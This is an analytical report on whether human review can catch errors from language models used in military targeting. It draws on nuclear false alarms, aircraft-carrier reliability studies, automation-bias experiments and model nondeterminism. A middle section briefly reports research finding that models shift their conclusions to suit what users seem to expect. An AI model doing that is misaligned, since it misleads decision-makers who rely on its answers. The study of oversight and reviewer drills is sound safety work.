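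Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, when satellites indicated a handful of incoming American missiles. Forden, Podvig and Postol explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that relations were much worse than in 1979, partly because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Petrov thought a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles and didn't trust the satellites, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, then showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today.

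The popular claim that Petrov saved the world is probably an exaggeration. The Soviet Union planned to absorb a first strike and then retaliate, so a satellite warning alone would not have led it to launch its missiles. The policy gave Petrov's superiors some slack as well.

### Sagan's test

These alarms can be read as failures or as successes. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told President Carter in 1980 that another false alert might well happen, but that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable step. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan drew nearly the opposite lesson from similar records.

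Sagan compared two theories about whether organizations can keep hazardous technology safe. Researchers who study high-reliability organizations expect committed leaders, backups, constant training and learning from mistakes to keep it safe. Perrow's theory predicts that close calls will continue despite these measures, that some backups will cause them, and that organizations will learn poorly because they protect themselves from blame. American nuclear weapons seemed hard for Perrow's theory to explain, since none had ever detonated by accident. Sagan studied the history of the nuclear forces, found many more close calls than that record suggested, and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better.

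Sagan argued that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone much worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a crisis between the two countries. According to the National Security Archive, he also thought the alarms were symptoms of deeper design problems, which officials avoided confronting by blaming a cheap chip or someone who had loaded the wrong tape.

The evidence on learning is more mixed than this suggests. NORAD launched fighters in 1979 but not in 1980, and it changed the format of its test message after the chip failed. Bruce Blair, a nuclear command specialist whom the Archive also cites, wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 without setting off alerts. Sagan therefore seems right that serious faults kept appearing, but it is less clear whether people were getting better or worse at recovering from them. People can always read a near miss either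 as proof that the system nearly failed or as proof that its safeguards worked. Sagan's point about a crisis is the best reason to favor the first reading, because safeguards that depend on calm are weakest in a crisis, when people most need them.

### Why the cases don't give an accident rate

Leveson and colleagues report that officials found more than 130 mistakes behind the Black Hawk shootdown. An equally thorough inquiry into an ordinary day might have found dozens. AWACS crews must have lost track of helicopters on many other days, but no court-martial examined those days, so it is impossible to know how often the same mistakes were harmless.

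Many near misses that could offer lessons are never recorded. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false information from its own computers and communication equipment, although it estimated that this happened two or three times a year. On May 28 of that year, the faulty chip had already caused two command centers' screens to show thousands of false missiles for a few seconds, and the public did not learn of it for decades. Fear of punishment also distorts what people tell investigators. The F-15 pilots' explanations changed significantly in the week after the shootdown, once they faced a possible court-martial.

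Even when both the accidents and the uses are on record, it isn't obvious what to divide by to get an accident rate. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 percent. Per coalition flight, the rate was about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board pointed out that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the rate about one in a million or less. An army could make its language model look safer or more dangerous than the Patriot by choosing which of these figures to compare it with.

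## Field studies: aircraft carriers and opaque software

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who later wrote about the Vincennes, began a study at the University of California, Berkeley, of why some organizations ran hazardous technology with far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory had led them to expect. They called these high-reliability organizations and studied routine work in air traffic control, at a California power company and in flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers.

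A headquarters that uses a language model might try to copy the carriers' habits. Whether that would work depends on how much those habits rely on equipment that the crew understands and that doesn't change.

### A million settings

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe following two carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, through training and across the Pacific to the South China Sea. The researchers relied heavily on watching people work. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that questionnaires and formal interviews were of little use because researchers need to know roughly how a place works before they know what to ask.

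One senior officer compared an aircraft carrier to San Francisco Airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side, where aircraft land and take off at the same time amid live bombs, salt water and oil. The officer added that the people working there are about 20 years old, and that half of them have never seen an airplane up close.

A carrier stops landing aircraft with steel cables across its deck, connected to machines called arresting-gear engines. Sailors set four of these by hand for each aircraft's weight and speed. An engine set for too heavy an aircraft can tear out the hook that catches the cable, and one set for too light an aircraft can let the plane roll off the end of the deck. By April 1987 the Enterprise had handled 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, with no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Experienced crew members thought the whole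 fleet had made perhaps six or seven serious errors of this kind in twenty years, and Rochlin and colleagues put the rate at about one in a million.

In the illustrative chain, 20 of each day's 1,000 nominations are wrong. To let through only one wrong nomination per million reviewed, the reviewers could miss only one of every 20,000 wrong ones, or about one every three years. Judging whether a building is a headquarters is also harder than checking an engine setting, which has a correct value that anyone can look up.

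### What the crews did

Almost the entire crew of a carrier changes every forty months. Rochlin and colleagues credited three things with preserving the crew's skills. Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, often spend many years in one trade and move between similar ships. Many officers have served on other carriers. Newcomers arrive a few at a time, so someone is always available to teach them. Rochlin and colleagues also thought the turnover helped, because newcomers questioned routines that a settled crew might have stopped noticing.

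Crews train continually, and more intensely before a deployment. After a refit, the crew spends many weeks handling aircraft one at a time, then many more gradually increasing the number on deck. On one carrier, the Navy cut this period by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise. The researchers saw that the risks had risen.

During landings, as many as a dozen people around the ship may listen as others call out the arresting-gear settings. Experienced sailors listen mainly for departures from the routine. Separate teams in different compartments set the four engines, so all four settings can be wrong together only if the tower gives the wrong order. The Navy knew a common-mode failure could occur there, so the tower has further checks of its own.

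Even the most junior sailor on deck has the authority, and the duty, to suspend flight operations without asking anyone. Superiors may criticize the decision later, but they don't punish a sailor for being wrong. Roberts writes that in busy periods and emergencies, whoever has the expertise makes the decisions, regardless of rank, and the normal hierarchy resumes afterwards. This is the optimists' answer to Perrow's dilemma about control. Williams and Yampolskiy summarize it as centralizing goals and culture while leaving decisions to the people on the spot.

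Karl Weick, who joined the Berkeley researchers early on, later condensed such findings into five principles with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich applied them to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), which the first two columns below mostly follow. The last column is an inference about what each principle requires of the equipment.

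| Principle | What people do | What the equipment must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Report and study every small mistake and near miss | People can see small failures and learn their causes |
| Reluctance to simplify | Look for several explanations of an odd event | People can get at the original evidence |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a few people aware of the whole situation | People can tell normal behavior from abnormal |
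| Commitment to resilience | Practice handling surprises | Last month's experience still applies, and there is another way to do the job |
| Deference to expertise | Let whoever knows most decide | Somebody understands it |

### Did these habits make the carriers safe?

Leveson and colleagues object that the Berkeley group watched carriers in peacetime, when the flights were for training and a captain could cancel them in bad weather without losing much. In war, safety competes with the mission. Rochlin and colleagues had acknowledged this themselves, writing that crews accept more risk in wartime and that the "can-do" Navy is reluctant to admit that a ship isn't ready. This seriously limits how well the carrier findings apply to targeting, since most strikes happen in wartime.

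The carriers also had slack, because crews could delay aircraft or send them elsewhere. Leveson and colleagues conclude that the operations weren't tightly coupled, so their safety doesn't refute Perrow. The Berkeley findings suggest a partial reply, because they trace the slack to how crews were trained and organized rather than to generous staffing. A ship has little room for extra sailors, so most backups were people with other jobs who had learned to step in. Units also normally worked below capacity so that they could take over one another's tasks. A headquarters that cut posts because a model had made its analysts faster would lose this kind of slack.

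Of the objections, the one about stable technology most weakens the case for applying the findings to language models. La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, wrote that these organizations had "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work. Leveson and colleagues reply that such knowledge is not available for most risky systems, and that carriers had seen only a few major changes in about 75 years. Rochlin and colleagues describe some of those changes. After 1946, angled decks and jet aircraft forced crews to relearn how to launch, land and park planes, with no books to guide them. So crews could adapt to new technology, but they had years to do it. The Navy also tended to adopt a new method only after some unit had shown in the field that it worked better. In the 1980s, sailors still used grease pencils to record data from sophisticated radars.

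Finally, the Berkeley group chose organizations that had already succeeded. Without carriers with poor records for comparison, nobody can tell which habits mattered. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, explains that the group did this deliberately to understand how such organizations worked, and never meant to take a representative sample. Roberts concedes that most researchers in the field still select cases this way, and that the group may have solved the wrong problem by studying only flight operations. In the same period, the Enterprise landed its aircraft safely but ran aground on a rock off San Diego.

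Perrow accused the researchers of getting too close to the crews to judge them objectively. Rochlin came to prefer the label "reliability-seeking", since it doesn't imply that an organization has reached a fixed standard. The correction is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because an organization can seek reliability and still have accidents.

Good habits can also disappear quickly. APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, describes how reliability collapsed within hours aboard the submarine USS Greeneville. The sonar operator and another technician did not question their captain, although their jobs required it. On carriers, an investigation of a jet mishap found that easy access to Wi-Fi was weakening crews' commitment to professional excellence, according to Seck (2025), in *Is carrier Wi-Fi distracting sailors?*

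Organizations can apparently adopt the practices deliberately. Dietterich, citing Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, reports that the Navy introduced them on its Aegis cruisers after the Vincennes shot down the airliner. Another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, shot down a Navy jet in 2024, but one accident in 36 years is weak evidence about whether the practices work.

The studies make a reasonable case that such habits help people manage hazards they know. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, cites Roberts's work to argue that an organization can stay safe with unreliable components if it actively manages their known limitations. But it is hard to find out what a new language model's limitations are.

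### AI on carriers so far

The Carl Vinson had an ambitious information system called ZOG as early as 1983, running on a network of 28 small computers. Rochlin and colleagues observed that ZOG could work as intended only if someone entered almost complete knowledge of how the ship operated, which probably no single person had. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by the United States Navy* (Sloane, 1991) presented the Navy's experience with AI as a case study of a failure.

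A language model doesn't need such a complete database, but it learns mostly from text, and carrier crews had written down little of what they knew. One senior chief said of the written procedures, "You have to know it, but it rarely helps when you really need it." A model could learn the manuals and still lack the chiefs' knowledge.

There seems to be no published field study of a crew using a language model on a flight deck. DVIDS's *Ribbon Cutting Ceremony Marks Opening of Aircraft Carrier Readiness Operations Center* describes a Navy center ashore in Norfolk, Virginia, that uses AI to analyze carriers' maintenance, supplies, staffing and training. That work is usually slow enough for people to check. In a July 2026 article in CIMSEC's *Future Tech* section, John Babick argues that AI on a destroyer should be bounded, transparent and resilient, and asks whether sailors will be willing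 to use it without letting it do their thinking. The Berkeley group's original agenda included a similar question, whether new technology might disturb the working habits that kept people safe. For language models in combat units, the answer still has to come mainly from reasoning about each habit.

### Seeing and explaining small failures

An experienced sailor can hear a wrong setting because the right ones follow a strict routine. A language model's answers vary too much for people to catch errors this way, and its omissions are easy to miss. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) finds that advanced models shift their conclusions to suit what a user seems to expect, and that more capable models do so more. It warns that organizations may unknowingly bring this instability into their decisions.

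So a headquarters can't rely on people to notice small failures as they work, but it can keep better records than the carriers did. When someone corrected an arresting-gear setting in time, nobody had to report it, so the Navy had no count of these near misses. Software can store every question, answer, source document and model version, and a reviewer can mark each correction with a keystroke. Staff could also compare a random sample of summaries with the original reports. If 2 percent of summaries had a serious omission, checking 50 a day would find about one daily.

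Finding the cause is harder. A sailor who misheard an aircraft's weight can say so, and the crew can fix the noisy circuit. Nobody can fully trace why a model omitted a report, and the model's own explanation may be wrong. But staff may find a pattern in the logs, such as the model tending to drop the last item in long messages. They could then split long messages, which is a decent substitute for understanding the cause, at least until the supplier replaces the model.

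The principle of reluctance to simplify is harder to follow, because summaries are meant to simplify. Reviewers can follow it only if they can easily open the original reports and have time to read them.

### Who is the expert?

On a carrier, a chief who has spent fifteen years with arresting gear knows both the machine and the job. With a language model, the supplier's engineers know how they trained it but may know nothing about targeting, while an analyst who has studied one district for years may know nothing about the model. The analyst is still the expert on the district, so a headquarters can and should let that analyst overrule the model about a building there. But there may be no expert to defer to on whether to trust the model with a kind of message it hasn't handled before.

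*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) offers a possible substitute, treating people as "handlers" who work with an opaque system rather than just use it. A dog handler can predict a dog fairly well without understanding its brain. A headquarters could similarly give a few people the job of learning the model's habits, keeping the error log and advising everyone else. But handlers need time with the same dog or the same model, and they get tired. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests treating human judgment as a finite resource, which is a reason to save handlers' attention for unusual cases.

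Some engineers try to build the principles into the software. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes organizing AI agents along these lines. In *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a system collects several answers from language models and uses the consensus, which the paper treats as deference to expertise. Deference to expertise lets one petty officer who knows the arresting gear overrule a room of officers who don't. Voting does nearly the opposite, because the majority can overrule whoever is right. It isn't a substitute for an expert, though it may still remove random errors.

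### A crew that changes overnight

If an aircraft carrier can stay safe while replacing its entire crew, it might seem that a headquarters can stay safe while its AI model keeps changing.

A carrier crew that turns over in forty months loses about 2.5 percent of its members a month, and the rest remember how things work. But when a supplier replaces an AI model, every analyst and reviewer gets the new one at once. Some of what they learned from the old model is now wrong, and no senior colleague has experience with the new one.

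The crew's training after a refit is a better guide. A headquarters could treat a new model version like a ship just out of the yard. It would start with a few nominations an hour, which staff would also work through by hand, and raise the number only as the results hold up. If this takes three weeks and a new version arrives every four, the staff will spend most of their time in training. They would need to skip some versions and accept using an older, perhaps less capable model.

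### The right to halt

The right to halt survives best, because a reviewer doesn't have to understand a model to stop a nomination that looks wrong. Mistaken stops also cause fairly little delay. If each of the twenty desks in the illustrative chain wrongly stopped all work for fifteen minutes once every ten days, there would be two stops a day. Together they would delay about 20 of the 1,000 nominations, assuming nominations arrived evenly.

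Leveson and colleagues explain that halting works well on a carrier because a sailor who waves off a landing sends the aircraft back into mostly empty sky. This is almost always safe, so the sailor doesn't need to know what is happening elsewhere. At a busy airport, however, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Halting a strike on a warehouse is like the carrier case, since the warehouse will still be there tomorrow. But halting a strike on a launcher that is about to fire on friendly troops can get those troops killed, so the reviewer needs to know more before doing it.

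Dietterich would also let AI systems halt operations when they detect overconfidence or complacency in the human team. That seems reasonable where stopping is safe, but in air defense a false halt could be as deadly as a false alarm. His advice against using AI where the surrounding organization can't be highly reliable is more useful here. He gives the example of face recognition, which produced 2,451 false alarms and 234 correct matches in 15 deployments by police in South Wales. Officers could manage that many false alarms if they had time to check each one, which they wouldn't have in a gunfight.

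Stopping the model altogether also requires another way to do the work. Staff would have to practice working without it regularly, as part of the commitment to resilience, or they would hesitate to switch it off.

### Drills with planted faults

Because a model's real failures are hard to see, a headquarters could test its reviewers with deliberate errors. It might plant ten false nominations a day among the thousand, such as a folder whose summary omits a report that the building is a clinic, and count how many the reviewers catch.

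Suppose reviewers normally catch 90 percent of planted faults, but a new model version's summaries are so persuasive that they now catch only 70 percent. If the headquarters plants 30 faults over three days, it should expect reviewers to miss three at the normal rate and nine at the lower one. If it investigates whenever they miss seven or more, it will detect the drop about five times in six and raise a false alarm less than 3 percent of the time, provided the misses are independent. The drill can therefore reveal a drop within days, whereas waiting for accidents could take years. However, it measures only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant, and its results will look too good if reviewers learn to recognize planted folders.

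Drills with planted nominations also create a new hazard, because one could get into the live list of targets, just as a simulated attack got into NORAD's live warning display in 1979. The headquarters would need to mark each planted folder in a way that reviewers can't see but that makes the weapons software reject it, and to test that rejection before the first drill.

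## Experiments on people: when human review stops an error

Psychologists have run drills much like this one since the 1990s. They give people a machine that is usually right, make it fail a few times, and count how many of the failures people catch. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to miss a problem the machine didn't flag, or to follow a wrong instruction. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgment.

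Militaries rely on human reviewers as a buffer between a wrong nomination and a strike, so it matters which of these tendencies is stronger, and when.

### Better on average, worse when the machine fails

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes how 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centered with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that signaled when to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

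The aid failed to flag six of 100 events that needed a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, or 41 percent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 percent. On six other events, the aid gave wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, or 65 percent, although the correct information was on the same screen. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more mistakes of both kinds.

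Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A headquarters that looked only at average accuracy would miss that the students had largely stopped acting as a separate check on the aid. If they had stayed as alert as the students without it, the student and the aid would both have missed only 0.18 events in 100. They both missed 2.44, nearly fourteen times as many.

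Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tried several remedies on 144 students. Pairs made as many mistakes as students working alone. Ordering students to verify every instruction from the aid didn't help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but they missed just as many events when the aid was silent. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, and might have helped more without them.

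### Pilots and radiologists

Professionals, like students, can fail to catch a computer's error. In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, nearly all the airline pilots shut down the engine after a cockpit display showed a false engine-fire message, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The experimenters had reminded them beforehand that they could check five other indicators. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

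Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who privately felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there, much as some of the Vincennes crew remembered a descent that had not happened.

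Radiologists have shown the same weakness. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Radiologists might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong this often, so the exact figures may not apply to a hospital, let alone a military headquarters.

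### Survey respondents, cadets and soldiers

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed pictures of aircraft to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. When the advice was said to come from an AI, people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people who knew somewhat more and 16 percent for those who knew most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people rely on it more than no knowledge does. But changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these figures measure how much people relied on the advice, not how well they checked it.

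*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who did the same task in the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

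The cadets' training in AI may explain the difference, although Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 percent of the aircraft, while the public identified 52 percent, barely better than guessing. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference in automation bias after adjusting for practice scores, but the adjustment may not account for everything that separates the two groups.

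Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This may not show strong algorithm aversion, because the count probably includes people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to change. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, about the number expected if it included every easy round with AI advice. The experiment also couldn't test whether people miss things when the AI is silent.

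*Black Box Warfare*, a 2026 article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closer to real targeting. It tested a replica of an AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Schneier (2026) quotes the main result in *AI for Military Support*: participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

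One of Schneier's readers wondered whether people behave differently when they know researchers are watching, since operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, reportedly approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Even if the aversion carries over to war, it doesn't show that soldiers catch errors, because a reviewer who distrusts every AI nomination equally will reject a missile launcher as readily as a clinic.

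Opinion surveys provide even less evidence about checking. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Their answers help predict what they would accept but may not show how well they would check it, since the pilots who shut down their engines also had sensible opinions.

### Checking a language model's answers

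A language model can produce arguments for its answer, whereas the flight simulator's aid gave only short prompts. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant they could consult. Hidden instructions made the assistant right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Compared with unaided work, accuracy in the first experiment rose 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell 15 points when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. Participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2 percent of the time and overruled it 19.7 percent of the time, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

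Shaw and Nave tested whether people would check an AI assistant's answers more carefully if they had more time or a better reason to. Their second experiment gave half of its 485 participants a 30-second limit, and their third tested payments and immediate feedback on 450 people, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender study finds*. These changes affected how well people did, but a faulty assistant still made them less accurate. People who enjoy thinking hard resisted its mistakes better. An analyst who has studied a district for years might also do better than members of the public solving puzzles.

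The evidence from trained professionals is thinner. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians showed automation bias when using a language model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. It also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. This is a reason to be cautious about the explanations in *Black Box Warfare*, since making soldiers less averse to AI helps only if they still refuse bad nominations.

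There seems to be no published experiment in which trained targeting staff check a language model's summaries against the original reports, so estimates of how many errors they would catch are partly guesswork.

### An identification and a plan

Some outputs are much easier to check than others. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College article, points out that soldiers can in principle verify a machine's identification of an enemy vehicle, and engineers can retrain the machine if it was wrong. But nobody can know in advance whether a generated plan or a prediction of what the enemy will do is right. Even the outcome may not show whether a plan was good, because a plan can fail despite being the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a coincidence in the data.

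A target folder can contain both identifications and predictions. "This building is a headquarters" is an identification, which a reviewer can check against drone footage and intercepted messages. "Destroying it will stop tomorrow's attack" is a prediction. A model's record of correctly identifying hundreds of buildings does not by itself justify trusting its predictions, though both may appear in the same paragraph and be worded with the same confidence.

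Reviewers can still check parts of a plan, such as whether the trucks have enough fuel or a bridge can carry tanks, but it is harder to judge whether the whole plan is a good idea. Breaking Defense (2026) describes a US Air Force trial in which people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, only 48 percent of which were judged viable. The AI did better, although the scenario was deliberately unfamiliar to the human planners. In other recent Air Force tests, planning algorithms made subtle errors. An officer who needs 19 minutes to write a plan, and produces a viable one about half the time, is unlikely to find a subtle flaw in a machine's plan in two minutes.

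Reviewers also can't assess options that never reach them. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias, in which people misjudge the options they can see. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) similarly distinguishes tools that display battlefield data from language models that suggest courses of action.

### Four conditions for a working buffer

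A reviewer is likely to work as a buffer only with enough time, information that doesn't come from the same model, authority to refuse, and a manageable number of cases. In the illustrative chain, twenty reviewers provide 28,800 minutes of work a day if nobody takes a break. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, 1,000 nominations a day require 20,000 minutes, but 1,500 require 30,000, which is more than the reviewers have. The catch rates are invented, but 40 percent is not absurdly low, since Skitka's students resisted only 35 percent of the wrong instructions.

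| | 1,000 nominations a day | 1,500 nominations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Review time needed | 20,000 minutes | 30,000 minutes |
| Share of capacity used | 69% | 104% |
| Daily growth of the backlog | None | 60 cases |
| Wrong nominations | 20 | 30 |
| Wrong nominations passed at an 80% catch rate | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong nominations passed at a 40% catch rate | 12 | 18 |

At 1,500 nominations a day, 420 are waiting after a week, and a new one waits seven hours for a reviewer. The reviewers could stop the backlog from growing by cutting 48 seconds from each review, which few people would notice. But to keep up with 3,000 nominations a day, they would have to finish each review in less than ten minutes.

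Reviewers need time to catch an error, but time alone is not enough, because a reviewer can spend 20 minutes rereading a summary that leaves out the patients in the clinic. A second reviewer may not help either, because the same summary can mislead both. If the summaries omit the decisive fact in the 12 cases that the weaker reviewers miss, a second person reading them will also miss all 12. Someone who read the original reports and caught 80 percent of those errors would miss only two or three.

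Two 20-minute reviews of every nomination would also take 139 percent of the reviewers' time, even at 1,000 nominations a day. Giving one reviewer the original reports takes less time and is more useful, but the reviewer still has to read them. Skitka's pairs had perfectly reliable gauges and didn't look at them carefully enough. One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group, which Aviation Today suggests also happens when one team member is a computer.

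The experiments don't test the authority to refuse very well, because participants could usually reject advice without penalty. Refusing is harder for a reviewer who must justify every refusal but no approvals, or whose superior keeps asking about the backlog. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures could instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Those procedures would then cause errors even if the reviewers were alert. Reviewers also need information to use their authority. In 1994, the commander aboard the AWACS could have called off the attack on the Black Hawks but never received the required report.

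The number of cases matters even when reviewers spend the full 20 minutes on each one. If a rise from 1,000 to 1,500 nominations tired reviewers and cut their catch rate from 80 to 40 percent, the number of wrong nominations they passed would rise from 4 to 18. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that commanders in wartime work through their prepared target lists in about two weeks and then demand more targets, faster. A headquarters could resist this pressure by limiting nominations or enforcing pauses.

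A more accurate model makes the reviewers' job harder in one respect, because it is difficult to keep looking for errors that are rare. In an eight-hour shift, each reviewer in the chain sees about 17 cases, and on average only one shift in three includes a wrong one. Pfaff cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

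A better model can still reduce the number of errors that get past reviewers, even if they catch a smaller share of them. Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of 20 wrong nominations, so 4 get through. If a better model makes only 10 wrong nominations, fewer than 4 get through as long as reviewers catch more than 60 percent. If their catch rate falls to 40 percent, 6 get through.

### Would it be better to remove the reviewers?

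Some evidence supports letting the model decide, given how badly people check its answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it evidently made poor use of its answers.

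In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI's confidence was high. The best policy in that experiment was to automate the high-confidence cases and send the uncertain ones to people.

Suppose the headquarters tried this. The model assigns high confidence to 900 of the 1,000 nominations, including 10 of the 20 wrong ones, which go through unreviewed. The reviewers now have almost five hours for each of the other 100 cases and catch 95 percent of the errors there. In total, 10 or 11 wrong nominations get through, slightly fewer than the 12 that poor reviewers would pass but many more than the 4 that good reviewers would.

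The policy therefore depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. That may be true of many fact-checking questions, but an outdated database entry could make the model confidently wrong about every folder that uses it. Mistakes in fact-checking are also rarely fatal. Removing the reviewers would let all 20 wrong nominations through each day, while reviewers who catch only 40 percent would stop 8 of them. Poor review is a reason to give reviewers more time and better information, or to send them fewer cases.

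Poor human review is dangerous because it can lead everyone else to assume the review is good and take less care. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing elements of judgment deeper into the system, so the person who approves a strike may be endorsing judgments that software made several steps earlier. Anyone assessing the review before the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, would need to know more than whether a person signed off.

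Ordinary statistics, such as approval rates, won't reveal how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose 20 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and reviewers never reject a correct one. Those who catch 80 percent of the wrong nominations approve 984 in total, and those who catch 40 percent approve 992. Asking the reviewers is not much better, because Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident even when they were wrong, and the pilots remembered cues that didn't exist. Drills with planted faults would show which reviewers catch more errors.

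## Tests of single models: varying answers and unannounced version changes

Knowing how a model behaves helps reviewers only while its behavior stays the same. A language model may answer the same question differently a minute later, which engineers call nondeterminism. Its supplier can also make a silent version change, replacing or altering the model or the software around it without telling users.

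### Why one question gets several answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every possible next token. Software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favors the highest-scoring tokens. At temperature *T*, a token with score *s* gets a probability proportional to *e*^(*s*/*T*).

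Suppose a model is describing a building, and the only plausible next words are "headquarters", with a score of 2, and "clinic", with a score of 1. At temperature 1, it writes "clinic" 27 percent of the time. At 0.5 the figure falls to 12 percent, and at 0.2 to less than 1 percent. At zero, the software always picks the word with the higher score, "headquarters".

Temperature zero should therefore produce the same answer every time, but it often doesn't, because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds 1.004 back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

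A difference this small matters when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model's next word was "know" in one run, with a probability of 49.75 percent against 43.91 percent for "have". In another run of the same question, "have" was more likely, at 46.65 percent against 46.64 percent for "know".

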